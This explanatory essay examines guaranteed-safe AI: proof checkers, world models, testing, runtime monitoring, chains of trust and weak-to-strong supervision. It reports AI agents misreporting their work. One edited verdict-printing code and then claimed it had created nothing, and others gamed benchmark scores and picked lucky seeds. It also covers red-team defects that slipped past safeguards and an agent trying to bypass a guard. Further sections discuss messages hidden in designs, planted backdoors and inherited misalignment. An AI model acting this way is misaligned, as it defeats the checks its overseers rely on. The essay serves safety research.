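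The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and the human reviewed about 5,000 lines of specifications. But the trusted base also contains up to 9,800 lines that no human reviewed, far more than MetaMath's 300. These include programs that read the input, code that prints the verdict and tools that enforce the rules. Philipp accepts this because the code has been tested heavily, and most of the input readers have a second, separately written version for comparison. The one that reads queries about computer arithmetic does not. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into it, the agents' own tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false verdicts. New tests now catch all 18.

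### Attacking the process

Part of the project checks that Verus has translated a program correctly into a query for z3. This needed a formal account of the language Verus translates from, and the account failed four of its six independent reviews. Each time, the agents' own tool had reported complete success. In the fourth review, the reviewer produced a false query that the system marked as correctly translated and certified, because two programs had read the same unusual symbol differently.

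Philipp then tested the whole system by attacking it. He first asked AI agents to deceive it, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop. One had already changed the code that prints the verdict, yet said in its final report that it had created nothing.

He switched to a fixed list of 61 planted defects. Five were false certificates and 39 targeted the translation step, and the system stopped all 44. The other 17 targeted the rules around the checkers, and 14 of them got through. Agents could change a frozen specification by a route the software didn't monitor, or hide an assumption in a place the search tool didn't cover. All seven tests that checked nothing passed. Altered printing code could print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

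Philipp closed the gaps, and a second run stopped every planted defect. He notes that this doesn't show the system would stop a new variant, because he designed the repairs around those defects. The protective software still runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent might be able to disable it if it tried. During the project, an agent doing legitimate cleanup tried to get round one of the guards, and a separate permission system stopped it.

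*f* covers the whole route from the frozen statement to the printed verdict, so even a perfect checker doesn't make *f* small if the author can edit either one. The most useful repair would be to keep both on a machine the author can't reach, which Philipp leaves for future work.

Protecting the statement completely would not make it correct. "A wrong specification can be frozen," Philipp writes, and he relies on human review and testing to catch a wrong specification. His reviewers found errors even in published standards, including a misplaced bracket in a definition that many solvers follow.

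His specifications were also unusually easy to get right. The core claim for one type of certificate, that a list of conditions has no solution, takes only 26 lines of Isabelle. It needs no world model because it concerns symbols rather than the physical world or people. The study is good evidence that AI agents can build trustworthy proof checkers under these controls, but it is a single project in which nearly all the agents ran the same model. The study also doesn't test whether people could review a specification of harm equally well.

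### Messages and side effects inside a correct design

A design may meet its specification and still contain something its users would not want. In an example Philipp gives from his own system, the specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false certificate. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outside party would satisfy the theorem, as would one that rejected valid certificates whenever it saw a hidden trigger. He built neither, but his system has no automatic test for them, so he leaves finding them to the people who review specifications.

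The author can also hide a message in choices that the specification leaves open. The tank proof holds for any drain rate from 2.5 to 3.5 units a minute. If the author can write the rate to four decimal places, it can choose among 10,001 rates, and its choice can convey log₂ 10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits, enough for two letters of the alphabet. A design with a thousand such numbers has room for a page of text, perhaps with instructions for another AI or an attempt to manipulate the engineer who reads it.

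Ammann replies that the author should have to prove that its solution is unique as well as correct. It can then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, and that choice conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would limit the information that the choice of solution can convey. With *N* acceptable solutions, a single choice conveys at most log₂ *N* bits.

For the tank, the engineers could ask for the smallest drain rate that lowers the level by at least half a unit in every minute the drain is open. Since up to 2 units can flow in each minute, the only answer is 2.5 units per minute, and the proof is short. This leaves the author no choice in which to hide information, though it could still signal through the time it takes to answer unless the engineers release answers on a fixed schedule.

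Larger problems rarely have only one correct solution, and Dalrymple has sketched ways to handle this. If solutions differ only in the order of their parts, a program can sort them into a standard order. If they behave differently, the developers could try to prove an upper limit on how many kinds of behaviour meet the specification, which might limit the information the system could hide in its choice to perhaps 2 bits a day. If that still leaves too much freedom, he would have the system choose at random among the correct solutions and try to prove a limit on how biased its choices are. He had not worked out the details of this last method.

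A cap on information also helps only if people know how much is dangerous. One reader of Ammann's essay proposed assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and restricting people's use of the AI accordingly. Nobody knows what that number is, and it would presumably depend on whether the message was an argument or, say, a password that released another AI.

A sceptical commenter on the forum post introducing the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving that person insane. Dalrymple proposed largely avoiding the problem. He thought that until researchers solve alignment in an ambitious sense, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed in advance. That rules out general-purpose chatbots this capable, but he expected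 great economic benefits without them. One suitable use might be robots that install solar panels and talk to people only from a tightly structured script.

Dalrymple himself pointed out that a malicious system could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, and then prove that the design was safe. He thought further training could reduce this risk to an acceptable level by penalising needless complexity and any bias in choosing between equally complex solutions. He hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025.

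The commenter was not reassured that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people "only indirectly", and asked how developers who blocked hidden messages would know there was no other route to harm. A system can manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity, and penalties on complexity would probably remove helpful details too. The commenter thought testing such a method was a good idea, but that a successful test would mean only that nobody had yet found a way the system was unsafe.

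The commenter is right about the training penalty. Developers who rely on it must trust that training changed the author's behaviour as they intended, including when the author isn't being tested, and the proof was meant to replace that kind of trust. A proof of uniqueness doesn't have this weakness, because the checker can confirm it whatever the author wants.

But uniqueness limits only the author's influence over the design. If the tank's specification omits the neighbour's cellar, the only correct controller may flood the cellar, and even an honest author would have had to deliver it.

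## Testing a world model that may be wrong or slanted

A proof checker can't tell whether 2 units a minute is the right limit for the tank's inflow. A program could compare the limit with rainfall records, but that would test the model rather than prove it, because the records cover a limited number of days and the limit is meant to hold every day.

Like proof checking, testing does not require people to know the author's motives. Anyone with a rain gauge can compare the model with the rain. The tank's model permits a range of inflows, so a single minute with 2.1 units refutes it, but no number of minutes inside the range can prove it right.

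### Data the author never saw

The simplest test is to withhold some records from the author and see whether the model holds for them. Suppose a storm heavy enough to break the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming on any given day, independently of other days. The probability that 100 days of withheld records contain no such storm is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so the wrong model passes about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the engineers would need about 3,000 days of records, or more than eight years.

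Usually nobody knows how rare the storms are, and engineers have to estimate it from a record without any. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean days, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a storm is about 3% a day, so the engineers can't exclude a storm every month or so. If storms were more frequent than this, fewer than one such record in 20 would be clean. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail, so a hundred consecutive summer days are poor evidence about November.

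In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined what this means for software that lives depend on, where designers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish reliability this high.

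Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would complete a million clean miles about 37% of the time, and the 95% upper confidence limit is three in a million. More seriously, they warn that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the test record out of date. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so they think developers should assume that the future will differ from the test data.

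Engineers don't have to wait for a storm, though. They could pump water into the tank's inlet pipe and measure the most it can carry. If the pipe can't pass more than 4 units a minute however hard it rains, an afternoon of testing gives a better limit than 3,000 days of watching. This works because engineers understand how pipes behave. As an example of how much such understanding can help, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

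Dalrymple and colleagues propose another test for machine-learning systems that generate many candidate world models and give each a probability. Scientists can check how much probability the system gives to models they already accept. Hydrologists, for example, could check the probability it gives to their own model of storm runoff. If that probability is close to zero even though their model fits the records well, something has gone wrong.

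A slanted author could pass this test by giving the hydrologists' model a 30% probability and a much milder model the other 70%. If the hydrologists' model implies a 10% chance of overflow in a year and the milder one implies none, the weighted average is only 3%. The engineers can prevent this by requiring the proof to hold separately for every model with more than, say, 1% probability. Any model the author adds can then only make the requirement stricter. But the test doesn't help where scientists have no accepted model, and it reproduces any errors in the model they do accept.

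### Widening the limits

If the engineers distrust the author's limit, they can raise it without knowing why the author chose it. If model B allows everything that model A allows, and more, then a controller that is safe in every case B allows is also safe in every case A allows. So widening a limit can never let through a controller that is unsafe under the original one. For the tank, raising the inflow limit from 2 to 4 would mean fitting a drain that removes 4.5 units a minute and accepting a guaranteed level of 94 instead of 92.

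The main reply to people who say the world is too complicated to model is that a safety proof needs an accurate model, not an exact one, as Ammann stresses in her essay answering critics. Omohundro made a related point when a commenter objected that nobody can calculate the long-term motion of even three bodies under gravity, let alone the behaviour of a large neural network. He gave the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. Its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so we know without simulating its motion that its distance x from the centre can never exceed √(2E/k). The commenter doubted that complex neural networks could be simplified this way. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still confine them within proven limits.

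Ammann also gives an example of a rough but useful model. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which Ammann considers good enough for beating most people. In Google DeepMind's published results, however, the robot won only 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to all the most advanced players. The example still supports her claim that a model can leave out most of the physics, but a robot that loses a point does no harm, and Ammann acknowledges that the springs had no certified limit on their error.

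Widening a model's limits, however far, doesn't account for what the model leaves out. If the tank's drain leads to a sewer that backs up in heavy rain, water can enter through the drain, and raising the limit on the inlet pipe doesn't cover this. The engineers could add a catch-all term, such as "up to 1 extra unit a minute from anywhere", but they would be guessing at its size.

### Can anyone over-approximate biology?

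The sharpest dispute about widening concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would take a simulation of a whole human body. He added that the simulation would need a starting state as well as rules, and that scientists can't measure that state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to infer from observation.

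Ammann replies that Dickson is asking for more than a safety guarantee needs. She agrees that a precise forecast, such as how often an infected person will cough, would need an impossible amount of measurement. But to guarantee that a virus can't infect a human, she says, it is enough to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus isn't dangerous. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, for example, there would be 150,000 pairs to model, a large job but far smaller than simulating a body.

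She accepts that the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. She sketches a larger system around it, in which laboratories would prepare antibodies against every potentially dangerous fragment and refuse to synthesise any fragment they had no antibodies for. She says this is beyond current capabilities.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the underlying science is missing. He says that about 40% of human RNA is "just unknown", and that researchers recently found some of it assembling itself into rectangles in the gut but have little idea what it does there. He says a machine that could verify its DNA as safe for humans would need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This is a particular problem for an over-approximation, which has to include everything that can happen, even processes that nobody has discovered.

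The pairwise test checks whether any single pair achieves entry into a cell, so it could pass herpes simplex, which needs several of its proteins acting together to enter. A broader test that flags any binding would probably catch the virus, but Ammann notes that it would also flag many drugs. Ammann has shown that Dickson's whole-body simulation is unnecessary, but not that her smaller calculation is sound. Biologists would have to establish that for every route into a cell, including routes they don't yet know.

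In the scheme Omohundro describes, a biosafety board would approve sequences, and the machine would make only those carrying the board's digital signature. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. The proof would therefore cover locks and keys, which engineers understand much better than viruses. A list of approved sequences is also safer than a list of forbidden pathogens, because the machine refuses anything new until someone has examined it. But the board must make all the biological judgements, and somebody could still join short approved pieces together after they leave the machine.

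Another of Dickson's critics, Agustín Martinez-Suñé, objected that Dickson had set the standard too high, because the proposals allow a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that a limit of 1% is of little interest for a machine that might make a bioweapon, and that a proof offering even 50% confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one offering certainty. He is right about cases with a determined attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Floods involve no attacker who keeps trying, so a 1% limit on the yearly chance of a flood could be well worth having.

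Settings with no clear boundary are harder still, even when everything in them is software. One commenter in the same discussion imagined proving that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The world model would need to include the code of every server the program might reach. People are harder to model than servers, and Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

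Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, complained that supporters describe well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann replied that securing power and water systems would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the work, but securing those systems doesn't make a general-purpose AI safe to talk to.

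### Whether checking is easier than producing

Experts can also audit the model directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making this easier by favouring learned models that can be translated into ordinary language and back with very little error. The value of an audit depends on whether checking someone else's model is much easier than writing one.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is often no easier than finding one. In his view, people believe that checking is easier because they think of problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords. Those belong to NP, a class of problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, while deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops is impossible in general.

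One reply was that people who delegate work don't have to accept arbitrary programs. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Reviewers can likewise send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't.

His opponent granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that AI systems can point out the flaw, and that confirming it is then usually easy. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same argument about computer code. A programmer may take a long time to find a bug, but if an AI names the line and an input that makes it fail, the programmer can quickly see whether the AI is right.

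Asking an AI to look for errors in a world model works well if the error has left evidence behind. If the model sets a limit of "at most 2 units a minute", one genuine gauge reading of 3 refutes it. An AI that finds the reading in an old archive has helped, whatever its motives, because people can check the archive themselves. But if the dangerous event has never happened, a critic can offer only an argument, for instance that a warmer climate will bring heavier storms, and the engineers must judge it on its merits. A security researcher can prove that a program has a hole by breaking in, but a critic can't cause a catastrophe to prove that a model underestimates it.

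Experts do miss subtle errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, and Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anybody. A proof checker would have rejected a formal version of his proof, but reviewers of a world model have no such program. Wentworth also warns that people wouldn't notice flaws too subtle for them, so knowing of few flaws is weak evidence that few exist.

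His argument succeeds against anyone who expects people to check whatever model an AI hands them, but not against reviewers who reject everything they can't follow. Those reviewers throw away many good models, though, and might have none left for the most complicated systems.

### Monitoring and short deployments

A world model that has passed every test can still fail in use, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend continuing to test it while the system runs. Sensors check whether events fit what the model permits, and a backup system takes over if they don't. A self-driving car needs a backup because operators can't simply switch it off at speed. The backup needs its own smaller specification, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and a world model that assumes less about the road.

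In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system while a simple baseline controller stands by. Before each step, a program calculates whether the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety after that step. If not, the baseline controller takes over. The program only needs to look about two steps ahead, but it still uses a world model, so a large enough surprise within those two steps defeats the design.

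Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims certainty, but the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. With the monitor in place, a failure of the world model causes harm in the error budget only if the fallback also fails. Using the earlier figure of 0.134 for a day and a fallback that fails one time in 100, *m* falls to about 0.0013. The fallback's failure rate must be the rate during storms, when the power may be out and the sensors under water.

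Monitoring also works only if the sensors detect the mismatch and the fallback acts before the harm happens. There are several minutes for this in the case of the tank in a storm, but none once an engineered virus has left the building. A slow poison may do its damage before any sensor detects a mismatch.

Short deployments help for a similar reason. By the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule of Dalrymple and colleagues, a chance of error of 0.0001 at each step leaves the model right throughout with probability at least 0.905 over 1,000 steps and 0.999 over 10. (The rule assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step even given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, and errors may be linked in any way, the safe figure is 1 − nε, which is 0.900 and 0.999.)

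Cutting 1,000 steps into 100 deployments of 10 steps doesn't by itself improve the figure, because 0.999 to the power of 100 is still 0.905. The gain comes from what people do between deployments. Under the proposal, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode at the end of its period unless someone has verified it for redeployment. Engineers can use the pause to check the latest readings and the weather forecast. If the forecast lets them stand the system down before nine storms out of ten, ε for the remaining steps falls to about 0.00001, and the figure for 1,000 steps rises to 0.990. A short period is also easier to verify because the proof covers fewer steps.

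### An author who knows the tests

The arithmetic above treats errors as accidents. A dishonest author who knows which days the engineers will test can fit those days perfectly and slant the model everywhere else. Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the author is dishonest. An honest author's model fails 5% of the time because of mistakes, while a dishonest author who has seen the test always passes. After a pass, the probability of dishonesty rises slightly, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 10.5%.

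Keeping the test data secret and choosing it at random fixes part of this problem, but the author can still confine the slant to rare conditions. If it affects one case in 1,000, then 100 random tests miss it with probability 0.90, just as they miss the storms. The testers would do better to concentrate on the conditions in which an error would do most harm. If the slant affects one in 20 of the extreme storms, 100 tests drawn from extreme storms will find it with probability above 0.99. Even this may fail if the author's model is a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a builder can plant hidden behaviour in a network that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. This is a good reason to insist on a world model that people can read.

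The proof can help reviewers decide what to check, because it contains every step and they can see which premises it uses. The tank proof uses the upper limit on the inflow but not the lower one, so they can ignore the lower limit and concentrate on the upper. Better still, they can replace the upper limit with one of their own, based on the size of the pipe. The author then has no influence over that number, and a dishonest author would have to slant the model by leaving something out, such as the sewer.

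People lose this protection when only the AI can produce the numbers. In Ammann's virus test, the AI would probably supply most of the 150,000 results. If it falsified one result and biologists checked 1,500 randomly chosen results in the laboratory, they would have a 99% chance of missing the false one.

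## Starting from weaker and narrower AI systems

Some supporters of guaranteed safety favour bootstrapping. They accept that somebody has to trust the AI that writes the proof, but hope to start with one so limited that trusting it requires very few assumptions. For example, biologists would worry less about a falsified result among 150,000 if the AI that produced the results were too limited to falsify any on purpose.

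The argument works like the tank proof, in which the level starts below 92 and no single minute can take it to 92. Trust takes the place of the water level:

- People have good reason to trust some first system.
- A system at any stage can build or check a stronger one.
- If people have good reason to trust one system, they also have good reason to trust the next one, which it built or checked.

If all of this holds, trust extends to every system in the chain, including one able to write a world model for a power grid. But trust in an AI comes in degrees, so a step may lose some of it, whereas each minute in the tank proof preserves the condition exactly.

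### Two candidates for the first system

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add proved facts to a library. Its training data would be almost entirely mathematics and computer science, and it would never learn to communicate with people beyond formalising and reasoning about statements. They think this would limit its scope for seeking power. They also think such systems might do much of the proving at close to expert level while staying below ASL-4, the level on Anthropic's AI Safety Level scale that covers AI of roughly human intelligence and above.

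One proposal for making provers stronger is to train two models together. A translation model turns a statement in mathematical English into a formal language, and a proving model tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement is as useful in other proofs as the English one, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data for the translation model. The proof becomes training data for the proving model.

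The proof checker stays the same throughout, so it should not let a false theorem into the library, however strong the proving model becomes. But the model could still prove a different theorem from the one intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translation model wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the proof would take one line, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1). A loop that rewarded every provable translation would encourage such mistranslations. The usefulness condition guards against them, since a fact about odd numbers does not help in a proof that needs primes.

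This works in mathematics because theorems depend on one another, but hardly any theorems depend on a safety specification. If the translation model turns "the tank harms nobody" into "the level stays below 92", the proof succeeds, and no later proof fails in a way that reveals the specification ignores the cellar. So the loop may produce an excellent translator of mathematics without giving people much evidence about how well it translates statements about harm.

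Ammann's narrow assistants would help experts build the world model. At an expert's request, an assistant could draft part of the model, suggest edits, or look for consequences that would surprise the expert. For the tank, it might show the engineer a level that stays at 89.9 for a year, and the engineer would notice that the model leaves out evaporation. It couldn't show the engineer a flooded cellar, because the model doesn't include a cellar.

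davidad had already sketched a similar role for AI "modellers", some of them tuned to find events that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising. In both proposals trust passes through a human expert at every stage. This makes the chain of AI systems much shorter, but the work can't go faster than the experts can follow.

### Does narrowness help where people need it?

The case for trusting the theorem-proving agent depends on limits on what it has read. But computer science includes published methods of breaking into systems, bug reports on proof checkers and a large literature on AI safety. An agent that had read all this material would know a good deal about how people check AI systems.

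Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using broader systems to prepare the training material. An ASL-3 system would index the mathematical and computing literature, and similarly capable language models would extract and formalise the statements. ASL-3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. The checker would still reject false theorems, but a broad system would have chosen many of the definitions that the narrow one learned from.

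Developers can also give a general-purpose model access to nothing but a theorem prover. This limits what the model can do without limiting what it knows. It can't send messages or run a pump, but it can still slant the document it writes.

The larger difficulty is that narrow training leaves out information that some of the tasks require. An AI needs information about the world to write a world model, and about people to write a specification of harm. A system trained only on mathematics can't determine whether a storm brings 2 units a minute or 4. Proving requires no such information, so it is the easiest task to give to a narrow system. But a proof checker already protects people from a bad prover, so narrow training adds the least there.

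Engineers could divide the world model among specialised assistants, with one for rainfall, one for pipes and one for sewers. None would have enough information to plan a flood. But somebody would have to decide which parts to include and how to connect them, and could miss the backed-up sewer because no assistant covered it. An experienced engineer can do this for a tank, but for a model that spans most of science, connecting the parts may be the hardest job.

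Another option is to start with a system that is general but weak. A model that can't correctly describe two linked tanks is unlikely to write a false description that fools a hydrologist. Weakness is also easier to test than honesty, although a capable system might fail the tests on purpose. But a weak model would make many unintentional mistakes, and people would still need something stronger for the power grid.

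### How trust survives a chain

Suppose each step preserves trust with probability 0.98, given that every earlier step did. After ten steps, the probability that trust has been preserved is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. For it to be 0.95, each step would have to preserve trust with a probability of about 0.995, and the developers would need some way of knowing that the steps were that reliable.

More steps can still be better than fewer, because a system can probably check a slightly stronger one more reliably than a much stronger one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap between the weakest and strongest systems is divided into *n* equal steps, and each step has a 0.005 + 0.2/*n*² chance of failing. The chance that at least one step fails is then at most 0.005*n* + 0.2/*n*. That limit is 20.5% for one step and 6.3% for six, but it is back at 20.5% for forty, because every step adds a fixed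 0.5%. The best number of steps depends on how quickly checking becomes less reliable as the gap between systems widens, and nobody knows this for advanced AI.

These calculations assume that no later step repairs an earlier failure. If the failures are honest mistakes and each later system has a 50% chance of finding and fixing any one of them, a chain of ten steps, each with a 2% chance of error, ends with no unfixed errors at least 96% of the time. A dishonest system would have no reason to fix the errors and might protect them.

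An additional step doesn't reduce trust if a fixed proof checker examines its output. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker has any exploitable fault, the probability that all the checked proofs are sound is at least 0.999, whether there are ten or a thousand, because they all depend on the same checker. davidad had this in mind when he wanted AI heuristics that could affect how much computation a check takes but never its correctness.

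Suppose a project has seven such proofs and three modelling decisions that are each 98% reliable. Its overall reliability is about 0.999 × 0.98³, or 0.94. A hundred more proofs would leave this unchanged, but one more modelling decision would reduce it to 0.92. So the number of AI generations matters less than the number of steps that somebody has to judge. For the physical world, most of those steps are in the model and the specification.

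### Weaker models as supervisors

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the first well-known experiments on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5, which was far better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels. They also tried a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one, which helped with chess puzzles but did little for language tasks or for judging chatbot answers.

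Anthropic published a much stronger result on 14 April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

**(score with weak labels − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)**

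Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and the larger model would reach 90% with correct labels. If it reaches 88% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.9 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. On the invented scale above, the improvement would take the larger model from 74.6% to 89.4%.

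The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw their score each time, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test and probably overstates how well the method works. The method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

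The result is encouraging for bootstrapping where the problem is honest mistakes, because a strong model can learn to do better than the flawed labels it receives, at least where it already has a good grasp of the task. But the experiment gives little evidence about a strong model that is trying to mislead its supervisor, since nothing suggests that the 4-billion-parameter model was doing so. Wen and colleagues also calculated the score using correct labels, which developers don't have when they need a weak system to supervise a strong one on a new problem.

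Burns and colleagues raised the related worry that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' errors than to learn the truth. For example, a model trained on hydrologists' judgements might learn what hydrologists believe about storms, and those beliefs may be wrong for storms worse than any the hydrologists have seen.

Oddly, the chain in the experiment began with Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which devised the method that let a small model supervise a larger one and are far more capable than either. Anyone using that method to supervise a stronger AI would have to ask whether to trust those agents. People can test the method on problems whose answers they know, but not directly on the problems they want it for.

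The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct. On code, one grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups tended to be right. Agents also picked the random seeds that happened to score best. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when Wen and colleagues cut it to about ten over hundreds of hours. With a more practical limit, the agents budgeted their attempts.

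An AI that writes world models could exploit repeated attempts in the same way. If a wrong model has a 5% chance of passing a hidden test by luck, the probability that at least one of 20 independent variations passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Engineers should therefore record every attempt and use fresh data for the final test.

### Strong researchers, small subjects

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether AI could repair misbehaviour in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. A run lasted at most 48 hours.

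The agents had to make progress on every benchmark, because the overall score was a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

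For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents improved their score on only one benchmark, their results did not generalise. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

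The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

Chen and colleagues used a very capable AI to improve much smaller models, so their study doesn't show that people can trust the capable one. Its success also depended on benchmarks that people had already built. They say they chose these tasks partly because an objective score shows whether a fix works. They cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people's flawed judgement lets errors pass unnoticed. Building a world model falls between the two kinds of task, because people can score its ordinary predictions against rainfall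 records, but somebody has to judge what it leaves out.

Chen and colleagues did take some precautions that developers could copy. An agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and the paper stayed fixed afterwards. One monitor checked that the code obeyed the rules, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. However, the code monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent, so it was equally capable but may well miss the same problems.

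### A flaw that copies itself

Even if every step in a chain works well, the systems may pass on a flaw that nobody can see in what they write. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how this can happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in its own language, so that the old version compiles the new one. Thompson described the attack in stages:

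1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code will now find nothing wrong, but the compiled program still adds the password and inserts both changes into every later version it compiles. At each step of the induction, people wrongly trust the new compiler because they have read its source and an already trusted compiler built it.

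In 2005, David Wheeler presented a defence he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, that is unrelated to the suspect one.

1. T compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program, X, should behave as the source requires, though its machine code will differ from the suspect's because T does its job differently.
2. X compiles the same source code, and the result is a program Y.
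3. The investigator compares Y with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it and X are both faithful compilations of the same source, so they should produce identical output when they compile that source. Y should therefore match the suspect exactly, as long as the suspect originally compiled itself and compiling involves no randomness. If the suspect carries Thompson's flaw, X and Y won't, so the comparison will fail. T can be slow and can even have flaws of its own, provided they don't affect this test.

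A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but people must still read the source. Philipp's project used Isabelle as a similar outside reference.

Flaws can also pass between AI models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. They found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that an unrelated system would help here for much the same reason as it does with compilers.

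Wheeler's exact comparison doesn't carry over to neural networks. Two training runs normally produce different internal numbers even when nobody has interfered with either, so a mismatch is no evidence of tampering. Developers can still compare behaviour, but they will usually miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions.

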